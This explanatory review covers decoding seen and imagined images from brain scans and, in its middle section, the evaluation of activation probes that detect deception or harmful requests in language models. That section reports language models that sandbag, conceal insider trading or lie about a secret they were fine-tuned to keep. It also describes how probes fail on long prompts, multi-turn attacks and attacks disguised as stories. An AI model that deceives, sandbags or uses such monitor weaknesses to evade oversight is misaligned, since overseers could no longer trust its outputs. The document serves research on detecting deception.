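MIRAGE describes an image's content with 768 numbers from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. MindEye2 predicts about 428,000 numbers (257 × 1,664) for the same purpose. MIRAGE also predicts about 99,000 numbers that represent a caption and about 91,000 that represent a blurry layout of the picture. An image generator uses all three sets of numbers to produce 16 candidates, and the software keeps the one that best matches another set of features predicted from the scan. So only the image features that guide the generator are low-dimensional.

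Raters picked the right reconstruction for 78.3 per cent of imagined items with MIRAGE, compared with 74.0 per cent for Brain Diffuser and 73.0 per cent for MindEye1. On seen pictures, MIRAGE scored 84.2 per cent and MindEye1 84.3 per cent, so testing on seen pictures alone would not have shown MIRAGE's advantage on imagined items. Most of its lead over MindEye1 came from the concept words (77.7 against 65.7 per cent), while the difference for complex pictures was less than one point.

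The researchers ran ablations, removing or replacing one part at a time to find out which choices mattered. Replacing ridge regression with the networks from MindEye1 or MindEye2 lowered the scores on imagined images, and so did using larger image features. Text and image features together worked much better than either kind alone. The blurry layout and the selection from 16 candidates also helped. Training on detailed captions averaging 34 words worked better than training on the original captions of about 10 words.

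These ablations support the linear design, but they don't show that complexity helps with seen images and hurts with imagined ones, because the networks did worse on both. The seen images came from the new session and included unfamiliar shapes, so decoding them also required some transfer. The researchers scored the ablations with automatic image metrics, which they describe as particularly volatile on such a small dataset. They also designed MIRAGE after seeing how earlier decoders performed on these 18 items, so an independent test of the design would need new items.

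### Adjusting a decoder with a few imagined trials

Researchers who have some labelled imagery data can use it to adjust a decoder trained on seen pictures, a technique called domain adaptation. Olza, Soto and Santana (2024) tested 15 domain adaptation methods in *Domain Adaptation-Enhanced Searchlight*. Their 18 participants saw pictures of living and non-living things (dogs and scissors), then imagined one or the other after a spoken cue. Each method used 10 to 100 labelled scans from the imagery trials. Each trial produced seven scans, so 100 scans came from at least 15 of the 28 imagery trials.

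The best method overall adapts the weights of a linear classifier already trained on seen pictures. It did better than the unadapted decoder in 11 participants and worse in four, with no significant difference in the other three. Adding the imagery scans to the training set helped in 10 participants and hurt in seven. On a second dataset, with five participants and more than two categories, a different method worked best, so the best method may depend on the dataset.

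Olza and colleagues also fitted a separate decoder to a small sphere around each voxel, to map where in the brain decoding was possible. They could decode the imagined category in only one small region without adaptation, but across much of the visual cortex and in frontal and parietal areas with it. They took this as evidence that seeing and imagining share representations widely across the brain.

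The larger map is weaker evidence for a shared code than its size suggests, because adaptation exposed the decoder to the cue. The adapted decoder learned from imagery scans that followed a spoken instruction to imagine one category or the other, so it could have learned to tell the instructions apart. Those scans began about five seconds after the start of the trial, when the fMRI response to a spoken word would be near its peak. An arbitrary cue whose meaning changed between runs would have made this explanation much less likely.

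### Weaker and wider responses

Transfer is difficult partly because imagery and memory produce weaker responses than seeing does. More repetitions would compensate for weaker responses, but not for a difference in their shape, which Favila, Kuhl and Winawer (2022) also showed in *Perception and memory have distinct spatial tuning properties in human visual cortex*.

Nine participants learned to match four coloured dots to four patterns, and each pattern had its own position around the centre of the screen. They practised until they were 95 per cent accurate. In the scanner, they either saw a pattern with its dot or saw only the dot and recalled the pattern. In a separate session, Favila and colleagues measured which part of the visual field each point on the visual cortex responded to.

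The response peaked at the right position in every area examined, both when people saw the patterns and when they remembered them. Its average strength was 0.92 per cent of the baseline signal for seen patterns and 0.26 per cent for remembered ones. In V1, the response was 3.45 times as wide for remembered patterns, spreading over 131 degrees around the circle instead of 38. It was about twice as wide in V2 and 1.7 times as wide in V3. In three areas further along the visual pathway, the width was about the same for seen and remembered patterns.

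If V1's responses to seen and remembered patterns both followed simple bell curves, a point in V1 that responds most to a position 45 degrees away from the pattern would reach 2 per cent of the peak response when a person sees the pattern and 72 per cent when they remember it. Such a strong response could lead a decoder trained on seen patterns to place the remembered pattern in the wrong position.

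Favila and colleagues tested whether noise could explain the difference by adding it to the data from seen patterns. None of the simulations reproduced the width in V1 when they were as noisy as the real memory data, and only 10 per cent did when the signal-to-noise ratio was cut to an eighth of that level. Memory lapses would have affected the match only if they had occurred on half of all trials, but participants reported no memory or failed to respond on about 1.3 per cent. A model in which signals travel from later visual areas back to earlier ones accounted for the basic pattern.

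Mental imagery appears to be similar. In *Human brain activity during mental imagery exhibits signatures of inference*, Breedlove, St-Yves and colleagues also explain it with a feedback model. According to the summary of their results in *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery*, voxels respond to larger parts of the visual field and to coarser detail during imagery. Coarser tuning could explain why MIRAGE did better with compact image features, but the ablations didn't test this.

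### Timing that differs

fMRI is too slow to show when the brain activity for seeing and imagining overlaps. Researchers can examine this with faster recordings by training a separate decoder at each moment and testing it at every other moment. *An early effect of the parafoveal preview on post-saccadic processing* attributes this method, temporal generalization, to King and Dehaene. If a decoder trained at one time also works at another, similar groups of neurons are probably active at both. If each decoder works only at its own time, the active groups probably differ, as *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* explains.

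*Differential temporal dynamics during visual imagery and perception* used this method on MEG recordings from 25 participants who saw and imagined faces and houses. While participants looked at a picture, their brain activity went through distinct stages, and a decoder trained during the early ones worked only briefly. While they imagined a picture, the activity was more stable, and a decoder trained at one moment also worked at many others.

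Decoders trained on brain activity from about 160 milliseconds after a picture appeared, or from later than 300 milliseconds, could also identify imagined pictures. Decoders trained at 90 milliseconds worked on seen pictures but failed on imagined ones throughout the imagery period. A researcher who chose a training time only by testing decoders on seen pictures could therefore end up with a decoder that doesn't transfer to imagery at all. Imagery may still involve early visual processing, because averaging across trials would hide brief activity that occurred at a different time on each trial.

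Decoders were also generally more accurate when trained on imagined pictures and tested on seen ones than the reverse. This was unexpected, since the data from seen pictures are cleaner. The researchers suggest that seeing produces features that imagining lacks, and that a decoder trained on seen pictures learns to rely on them, like the second decoder in the toy example.

### Neurons that respond to both

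The strongest evidence that some of the code is shared comes from single neurons. In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, Wadia and colleagues recorded neurons in the ventral temporal cortex of epilepsy patients while they looked at objects and then while they imagined some of those objects. The study appeared in *Science* on 9 April 2026, according to Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026).

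Wadia and colleagues described each object as a point in a space of visual features, using 50 dimensions derived from an image-recognition network. About 80 per cent of the visually responsive neurons followed what they call an axis code. Each of these neurons has a preferred direction in the space, and its response depends on how far along that direction the object lies:

response = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀x₅₀ + constant

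With only two dimensions and no constant, a neuron with the axis (0.6, 0.8) would respond at 2 to an object at (2, 1) and at 3 to one at (1, 3). If imagery uses the same code, the neuron should also respond more strongly when the patient imagines the second object than when they imagine the first. This test is more demanding than checking whether the neuron becomes active during imagery, because a neuron could do that without following the same axis.

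About 40 per cent of the neurons with an axis code (43 of 107) used it again during imagery. This part of the study was fairly small, covering six of the 16 patients. Fleming and Dijkstra consider 40 per cent a lower bound, because noise can hide a real response. They also note that a visual code explained the activity better than one based on meaning.

The errors also suggest a visual code. Wadia and colleagues used the code from seen objects to pick the imagined object from a bank of images. The wrong choices often looked similar to the right one, such as a pot instead of a teacup, according to the Simons Foundation's *Seeing and imagining are handled by the same brain cells* (2026). But a pot and a teacup are also related in meaning, so such examples would be weak evidence for a visual code on their own.

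These recordings make it unlikely that fMRI decoders transfer only because separate circuits for seeing and imagining lie in the same voxels. They are also compatible with Favila's results, since they come from the ventral temporal cortex, a later visual area, and the large differences in tuning were in the early areas. But even in the ventral temporal cortex, seeing and imagining don't produce identical activity. A decoder could distinguish seeing an object from imagining one using a small number of neurons, and many neurons that responded to seen objects showed no detectable response to imagined ones. A decoder that gives those neurons large weights will do well on seen objects but poorly on imagined ones.

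### Choosing by the score that matters

A researcher should rank candidate decoders by their scores in the target condition, not the training condition. MindEye2 scored 3 points higher than Brain Diffuser on seen pictures but 18 points lower on imagined ones, so choosing by scores on seen pictures would select the worse decoder for imagined pictures.

Choosing a decoder and testing it on the same imagined pictures would overstate its accuracy, just as picking a probe's best layer on the test set does. So even when labelled imagined trials are scarce, researchers should choose the decoder on some imagined pictures and test it once on others. If they have no labelled imagined trials, they can use scores on seen pictures to rule out a decoder that fails even on those, as the method by Takagi and colleagues did in this benchmark, but they can't reliably rank the remaining decoders that way.

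## Testing activation probes outside their training data

Detecting deception in a language model poses a similar problem to decoding imagined pictures. Researchers can easily tell a model to lie and record thousands of examples, but they have few confirmed cases of a model lying when nobody asked it to. They therefore train deception probes mostly on requested or staged lies, and hope the probes will also detect other lies.

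### Building a deception probe

The best-known recipe for training a deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025), and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The researcher takes simple statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and inserts each as the model's answer to two different prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. The researcher discards the last five tokens of each answer so that the probe can't learn whether the statement is true. The remaining words are the same under both prompts, so their activations can differ only because of the prompt.

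A logistic regression then learns to tell the two sets of activations apart at one layer. To score a new response of n tokens, the researcher averages over the tokens:

score = (1/n) × [(w · h₁ + b) + (w · h₂ + b) + … + (w · hₙ + b)]

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, and w and b are the fitted weights and constant. The researcher usually sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses. Another version trains the probe on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth.

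According to Natarajan and colleagues, the original probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of each response's average. Correcting the mistake lowered the detection rate on role-play scenarios from 96 to 73.2 per cent but didn't affect the AUROCs.

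The recipe did much worse on a smaller model. When Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets and was 0.518 on sandbagging, close to chance. Model size may be part of the reason. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 open models, and all four tended to work better on more capable ones.

### From role-play to insider trading

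In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) investigated why such probes fail on new data. After discarding 140 ambiguous role-play responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they trained a probe on the remaining 59 honest and 172 deceptive ones, using layer-15 activations averaged over each response. They then tested the probe on three other datasets. For comparison, they also trained a separate probe on each of those datasets and tested it on held-out data from the same dataset.

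| Test set | What the model does | AUROC, trained on role-play | AUROC, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Confirm | Answers a request to confirm that it used no inside information, after hiding that it did | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Insider Trading Report | Decides whether to report its use of inside information honestly | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | Follows an instruction to do badly on some tasks | 0.606 | 0.869 |

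The probes in the last column could use only 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. These were enough for a good probe on every dataset, so the components contained the necessary information, but the role-play probe weighted the wrong directions.

As a toy example of how this can happen, suppose lies in role-play raise component A, which tracks flat denials, by 2 units, and component B, which tracks evasion, by 1. If the noise in both is equal and independent, the probe's best weights for A and B are in the ratio 2 to 1. Now suppose sandbagging lowers A by 1, because giving a wrong answer to a test question involves no denial, and raises B by 1. The probe's score changes by 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, so deceptive answers score lower than honest ones, even though B alone would have separated them correctly.

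Yoo and Skapars then searched for components that would let a probe trained on role-play data transfer to other datasets. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset, but they always fitted the probe's weights on role-play data. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. On held-out target examples, the selected components raised the AUROC to 0.929 for Insider Trading Report and 0.832 for Sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on those datasets.

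They call this an upper bound because the search uses target labels. It is also weaker evidence for a general deception signal than it looks. Even if role-play and sandbagging had nothing in common, about half of the 100 role-play weights would have the right sign by chance, and a search guided by target labels could find them. A general signal should also lead the search to similar components for each dataset. No component was selected for all three datasets, and only five were selected for two, compared with about four expected from random selections of the same sizes. This doesn't rule out a general signal, since a greedy search can choose different components that work almost equally well.

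A selection that used no target data is better evidence. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the most and least activating examples from role-play and asked it to describe the contrast. It also rated, from 1 to 10, how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. One component contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. They kept the 19 components that received a 6, its highest rating, in two separate runs. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on Sandbagging. The 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both, so the gain didn't come just from using fewer directions.

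The study covers one model and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars also didn't alter the components during a run to check whether the descriptions of what they carry are correct.

### Harmful requests from different collections

Probes that detect harmful requests can do even worse on new data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests in one public collection from harmless ones in another. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on held-out requests from the same collections, but they detected only 0 to 43 per cent of the harmful requests in two new collections that contained no harmless ones. Using larger models didn't help, and one probe on Llama 3.1 70B detected fewer than 1 per cent.

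Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful words in the requests and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63 to 92 per cent of the harmless versions as harmful. When the researchers also rephrased these versions, the probes' accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was right 84 to 100 per cent of the time on the original collections, so the probes' high scores there were little evidence that they detected harm.

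When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 per cent of the time on every dataset tested.

The training data explain much of the failure. Harmful and harmless requests always came from different collections, so a probe could learn each collection's phrasing, just as an EEG decoder can learn which block a recording came from. The near-zero scores also depend on a fixed threshold, so they don't show whether the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. The study is therefore good evidence against this way of training and testing probes, but weaker evidence that a probe can't learn to detect harm.

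### Short training texts and very long prompts

A probe can fail just because a prompt is longer than the ones it was trained on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts included whole code repositories along with a request. Harmless prompts of this kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

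A linear probe that averaged its scores across tokens missed 13.7 per cent of short attacks and 99.1 per cent of long ones. Suppose an attack takes up 10 tokens that each score +5, and the other 899,990 tokens each score −1. The average is about −0.9999, almost the same as for a prompt with no attack. Using the highest token score instead avoids this dilution, but then a single high-scoring harmless token can cause a false positive. One probe of this type caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82 per cent of long harmless prompts.

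Kramár and colleagues selected a probe design that takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of long harmless prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts. An older design worked about as well when trained on long prompts, but including them made training 22 times as expensive.

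The new design still missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and 42 per cent of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

### Where probes transfer

Other probes have transferred well, sometimes to data quite unlike their training examples. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true statements from false ones. The statements covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these five types worked on the other four, and the probes also worked on most of the existing deception tests.

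The probes failed in two situations, with AUROCs of about 0.55: when the model gave up its original answer to agree with the user, and when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, including these two. Some direction therefore works for all of them, but training on a single type of statement doesn't find it. The combined probe's success isn't evidence that it would work on a new kind of lie, because its training data included examples from every dataset.

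Ying and colleagues could explain almost all the differences in transfer with a measure of similarity between two probes' weights, w_A and w_B:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This predicted the AUROC with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. However, the formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on the test domain and works well there, a probe whose scores closely follow it will naturally work well too. The measure also requires a probe trained on the test domain, so it can't tell a developer in advance whether a probe will transfer to lies for which there are no labels.

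Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a likely reason for some of the failures. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which either answered normally or played one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the prompt alone revealed whether an answer was true, because every false answer followed a prompt to play such a character and no true answer did. When von Klinski and colleagues put true and false answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill's instructed-honesty probe on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

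They suspected that the probes had learned to detect disobedience, since models normally learn to be truthful and a lie breaks that rule. To test this, they asked the models for answers in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs below 0.5, so they tended to rank the wrong answer as more truthful.

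Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple true and false statements, and added questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. The new probe's AUROC was 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, although its training data included no such characters. Its AUROC was at least 0.900 on all three models. It also scored perfectly on the bracket test, which is less surprising because its training data were designed to separate truth from obedience. The result is good evidence that a probe can detect false statements in new contexts, but it isn't evidence that the probe detects an intention to deceive, since a model playing a flat-earther may not be trying to mislead anyone.

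*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tests probes on falsehoods that no prompt requested. Qwen3 models, which come from a Chinese developer, often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they appear to know the facts. The researchers trained their probes on 306 pairs of statements unrelated to censorship, with instructions to be accurate or inaccurate. However, they chose the layer and the wording of the instructions partly using ten questions about censored topics. On the smaller of two models, the probe detected false answers about as well as the model did when asked to check its own answer, but on the larger model the probe did worse.

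Probes have also transferred between languages and between models. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. After the activations of different models were converted to a common format, a probe trained on Qwen also detected lies in Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Controlling for response length gave mixed results across models, so length may explain part of that transfer.

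Changing the topic or language seems to harm a probe's performance less than changing how lying relates to the prompt. If lying breaks the prompt's rules in the training data but follows them in the test data, a probe that has learned to detect rule-breaking will give the wrong answer whatever the topic. Natarajan and colleagues found that, among 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the training prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5 per cent.

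They therefore tried prompts aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The best prompt for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they chose those prompts using the test results. A single prompt chosen in advance for all ten datasets reached only 0.721. In a fairer test on synthetic data, where they knew the type of deception beforehand, the probe for that type beat the original for 12 of 16 types.

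### Are requested lies like seen pictures?

Spontaneous lies are scarcer and harder to label than lies a model is told to tell, just as imagined pictures are scarcer and harder to label than seen ones. An instruction to lie also stays in the model's context, much as a picture stays on the screen, so a probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an overall AUROC of 0.94 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B. The detector was almost perfect on lies that followed an added instruction to deceive but, as we would expect from the comparison with brain decoding, it barely distinguished spontaneous lies from truthful responses.

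One possible cause of the gap is off-policy training data, meaning responses that the probed model didn't write. But a detector trained on the model's own, on-policy responses had the same gap. Yoo and Skapars cite *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* (2026) for the broader point that probes that do well on familiar data are sometimes unreliable on new data.

The comparison is less apt for signal strength. Imagery decoders work with weak responses and scanner noise, but activations have no such noise. Probes trained on the target data did well in Yoo and Skapars's study, and in Natarajan's study they had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. More examples of the same requested lies would therefore probably help less than examples that change which direction the probe learns. This difference is a matter of degree, because some imagery decoders also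 fail by relying on features that only seeing produces.

However, the datasets in those two studies mostly contain prompts that tell the model to deceive or give it a reason to. The studies are good evidence of a strong signal in such cases, but not when a model lies spontaneously. A probe could fail on spontaneous lies because it uses the wrong direction, because the activations hardly differ from those for honest answers, or because the model believed its false answer and the label is wrong. Training a probe on some spontaneous lies and testing it on others would help separate these explanations. A high score would suggest that the original probe used the wrong direction, while a low score would leave the other two explanations open. Casademunt's results suggest that a usable signal exists for at least one kind of falsehood that the prompt doesn't ask for.

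Cooney and colleagues studied another intermediate case, models fine-tuned to keep a secret. One model assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers checked for the hidden belief in the models' written reasoning. The median accuracy of the instructed-honesty probe, averaged over lies and honest answers, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the threshold accounted for part of the drop in accuracy. The probe was also close to chance when a prompt told an ordinary model to keep the user's gender secret, so fine-tuning wasn't the main cause of its failure.

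Another probe used the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to the question "did you lie?" Its accuracy was 0.85 when a prompt gave the model the gender secret, but its median accuracy on the fine-tuned models was only 0.65. In this case, how the researchers produced the lie does seem to matter.

### A test plan for a new probe

The studies above suggest that developers should fix a deception probe's layer, averaging method and threshold before testing it, and should set the threshold from the scores of whole responses.

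The developer should then test the probe on several domains not used in training and report each score separately. The average of Yoo and Skapars's three scores is 0.73, which hides the poor result on sandbagging. Training a second probe on each test domain also helps. If that probe does well where the original fails, the original is using the wrong direction. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses a similar range of test data for another concept. Its probes were trained on synthetic conversations, and the test sets included real-world dialogues and conversations in which a model uses software tools.

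The test data should include text about deception from a model that isn't deceiving anyone. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested Goldowsky-Dill's probes on sarcasm, games that called for wrong answers, and deceptive lines that the model translated or recited as an actor. The probes often raised false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues likewise found that the original recipe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

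The opposite test uses deception that the text doesn't reveal, and Cooney's models offer a way to run it. The model with the gender secret is lying when it denies knowing the user's gender, but not when it denies knowing the user's age. A probe should give the first denial a higher score. A second model that hides a belief about age would be a useful control, because the probe might just react to the word "gender".

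Finally, the developer needs to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic, where deception or misuse is rare. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7 per cent of short harmless prompts and caught 91.4 per cent of short attacks. If 100 prompts in a million were attacks, it would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 78 would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried sending uncertain cases to a language model. When they sent about 8 per cent of prompts, the combination had a lower estimated error than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

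Measuring a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. Even if a probe raises no false alarms on 3,000 independent harmless responses, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 false alarms per million harmless responses.

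## When the image generator supplies the picture

A deception probe outputs a single score, but a reconstruction of what someone saw or imagined is a picture. It contains far more detail than anyone can read from a brain scan. Much of that detail comes from an image generator, a neural network trained on huge numbers of pictures. A good generator produces a sharp, realistic picture even when the scan contains almost no information about what the person saw or imagined.

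### From scan to picture

Like the decoders in Kneeland's benchmark, most reconstruction methods predict features from a scan and then build a picture from them. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, call the first step, often a linear regression, the translator, and the features it predicts latent features:

brain scan → translator → latent features → generator → picture

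Brain Diffuser predicts three sets of features. One set produces a rough first image. The other two, CLIP features for the image and for its caption, guide a diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise in small steps.

The translator learns from one person's scans, while the generator has learned from pictures across the internet. If the predicted features describe little more than "large animal outdoors", the generator will still draw a particular animal, with fur, shadows and a background.

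When generators were weaker, a realistic picture was reasonable evidence that a method worked, because a poor translation usually gave a blur. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express what has changed as a ratio:

strength of evidence = P(convincing result | method works) / P(convincing result | method doesn't work)

In their illustration, a working method produces a realistic picture 95 per cent of the time and a useless one does so 90 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.06. Someone who gave the method a 50 per cent chance of working should raise that to 51 per cent after seeing a realistic picture. If the method instead has to identify the true image among 100 candidates, a working one might succeed 90 per cent of the time and a useless one 1 per cent. The ratio is then 90, and a success should raise the same person's estimate from 50 to 99 per cent.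 These numbers are invented, but the experiments by Shirakawa's group suggest that the first case is realistic.

### A dataset without shared categories

Shirakawa and colleagues tested two methods that use caption features, Brain Diffuser and one by Takagi and Nishimoto, and an older method that doesn't, iCNN. All three did fairly well on photographs from NSD, the dataset for which the first two were developed. The researchers then fitted all three to Deeprecon, whose test set contains artificial shapes and photographs from different categories than its 1,200 training photographs. Deeprecon had no captions, so online workers wrote five for each training image.

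The two caption-based methods still produced realistic pictures, but these resembled the targets much less than before. Even simple geometric shapes came out as realistic images. The iCNN reconstructions looked less realistic but stayed faithful to the targets on both datasets.

This comparison has some weaknesses. It used one participant from each dataset, and both iCNN and Deeprecon came from the same laboratory as the study. Deeprecon also has far fewer training pictures than NSD, which could have hurt the caption-based methods more than iCNN. Tests within NSD avoid this problem of fewer training pictures.

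### About 40 kinds of picture

NSD has about 30,000 scans per person, but Shirakawa and colleagues found that its pictures form only about 40 clusters when their CLIP caption features are mapped so that similar pictures lie close together. They could describe the clusters with single words such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test pictures fell into largely the same clusters, and many test pictures closely matched training pictures in both subject and layout.

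A translator could therefore do well on NSD by recognising which kind of picture a person was seeing. To test for this, the researchers compared the features predicted from each test scan with the true features of the test picture and of all 8,859 training pictures. With CLIP features, the true picture ranked first among the 8,860 candidates in almost 0 per cent of tests. Chance is 0.011 per cent and many of the candidates were similar, so the predictions could still have contained some information. But iCNN's features, which come from an image-recognition network called VGG19, did moderately well on the same task, so the scans contained enough detail for it.

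The researchers then left out one cluster at a time. To decode skiing pictures, for example, they trained the translator on every cluster except skiing, and compared it with a translator trained on the same number of pictures from all clusters. They checked which cluster's average was closest to the predicted features. When the relevant cluster was left out of training, accuracy was often 0 per cent, below the 2.5 per cent expected from guessing among 40 clusters, because the translator's predictions were closer to clusters in its training data.

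Yet the same predictions often scored above chance in pairwise identification, a common test in which the prediction only has to be closer to the true picture than to one other test picture. For example, a translator never trained on skiing might place a skier among the surfers. That cluster is wrong but probably closer to skiing than to a giraffe, so the prediction would pass if the other picture showed a giraffe.

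Shirakawa and colleagues give a formula for a decoder that can't distinguish pictures within a category. If the test set has k equally common categories, and the decoder wins a fraction q of comparisons between categories, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

When q = 1, the decoder scores 75 per cent with two categories and 98.75 per cent with 40, although it decodes only each picture's category.

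The human raters in Kneeland's benchmark also chose between two options. Category alone could have helped them with the natural scenes, but not much with the bars and crosses. Brain Diffuser still scored well above chance on the bars and crosses for pictures that subjects saw, so it seems to decode something besides the category, though much less than the pictures it generates suggest.

### Picking the best of five

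Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test image and presented the one most similar to the target. Ozcelik and VanRullen, who developed Brain Diffuser, did not select pictures this way.

To test what selecting the best picture could achieve on its own, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values across the test images, independently for each voxel. This preserved each voxel's range of values but destroyed any pattern specific to an image. They ran Takagi and Nishimoto's method on the shuffled data, generated five pictures per image and kept the best. Some of the results looked convincingly like the targets. Because the evidence is a set of examples, we know that the procedure can produce convincing pictures from data with no information about the target image, but not how often it does.

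A simple calculation suggests that it need not happen often. If each generated picture were equally likely to belong to any of 40 kinds, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five was of the right kind would be

1 − (39/40)⁵ = 0.12

or 12 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for a single picture. About 12 of 100 test images would then have a match of the right kind, which is plenty for a figure in a paper. Five pictures generated from the same features would be less varied than this, but choosing the most similar one also favours chance matches in colour and layout.

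The selection is a problem because it uses the target. MIRAGE avoids this when choosing among its 16 candidates, because it uses only features predicted from the scan.

### Output dimension collapse

Shirakawa and colleagues trace these failures partly to a property of ridge regression that they call output dimension collapse. Let X contain the training scans, one per row, and Y the latent features of the corresponding pictures. Leaving out the constant, the fitted weights are

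W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where λ sets the penalty, as before, and I is the identity matrix. For a new scan x, the predicted features are

ŷ = Wᵀx = Yᵀm, where m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x

Multiplying Yᵀ by m adds up the training targets, each with its own weight:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

The new scan affects only the weights m₁ to m_N, so the prediction always lies in the span of the training targets (the set of all their weighted sums). A cleaner scan or a different penalty doesn't change this.

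For example, suppose that three latent features stand for aeroplanes, giraffes and crosses, and that each of three voxels responds mainly to one of them. The training set has one aeroplane, with target (1, 0, 0) and scan (1, 0, 0), and one giraffe, with target (0, 1, 0) and scan (0, 1, 0). The person then sees a cross, whose true features are (0, 0, 1), and the scan is (0.6, 0.2, 1). With λ = 1, the weights are 0.3 and 0.1, so the prediction is

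0.3 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1, 0) = (0.3, 0.1, 0)

The third voxel responded strongly to the cross, but the third feature is still zero, as it would be for any scan. The squared error is 0.3² + 0.1² + 1² = 1.1, and no choice of weights could make it less than 1. Given (0.3, 0.1, 0), a generator that always draws something realistic would probably draw an aeroplane.

Real clusters are less extreme. Pictures of giraffes differ from one another, so thousands of them may span many directions. But the differences within a cluster are small compared with those between clusters, and noise in the scans can hide them, so predictions still tend to stay near the training clusters.

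In simulations, Shirakawa and colleagues kept the training set at 500,000 samples and varied the number of clusters. The regression never identified a new cluster when trained on only a few, but with enough training clusters it identified new ones as well as familiar ones. The number required grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, so the training data had to cover the main directions but not every combination of features. More scans of the same 40 kinds of picture would therefore help much less than scans of new kinds.

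### When choosing voxels helps

*Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2026) showed that a small training set can cause the same problem without any clusters. With 1,200 training pictures and about a million latent features, the predictions can vary in at most 1,200 directions.

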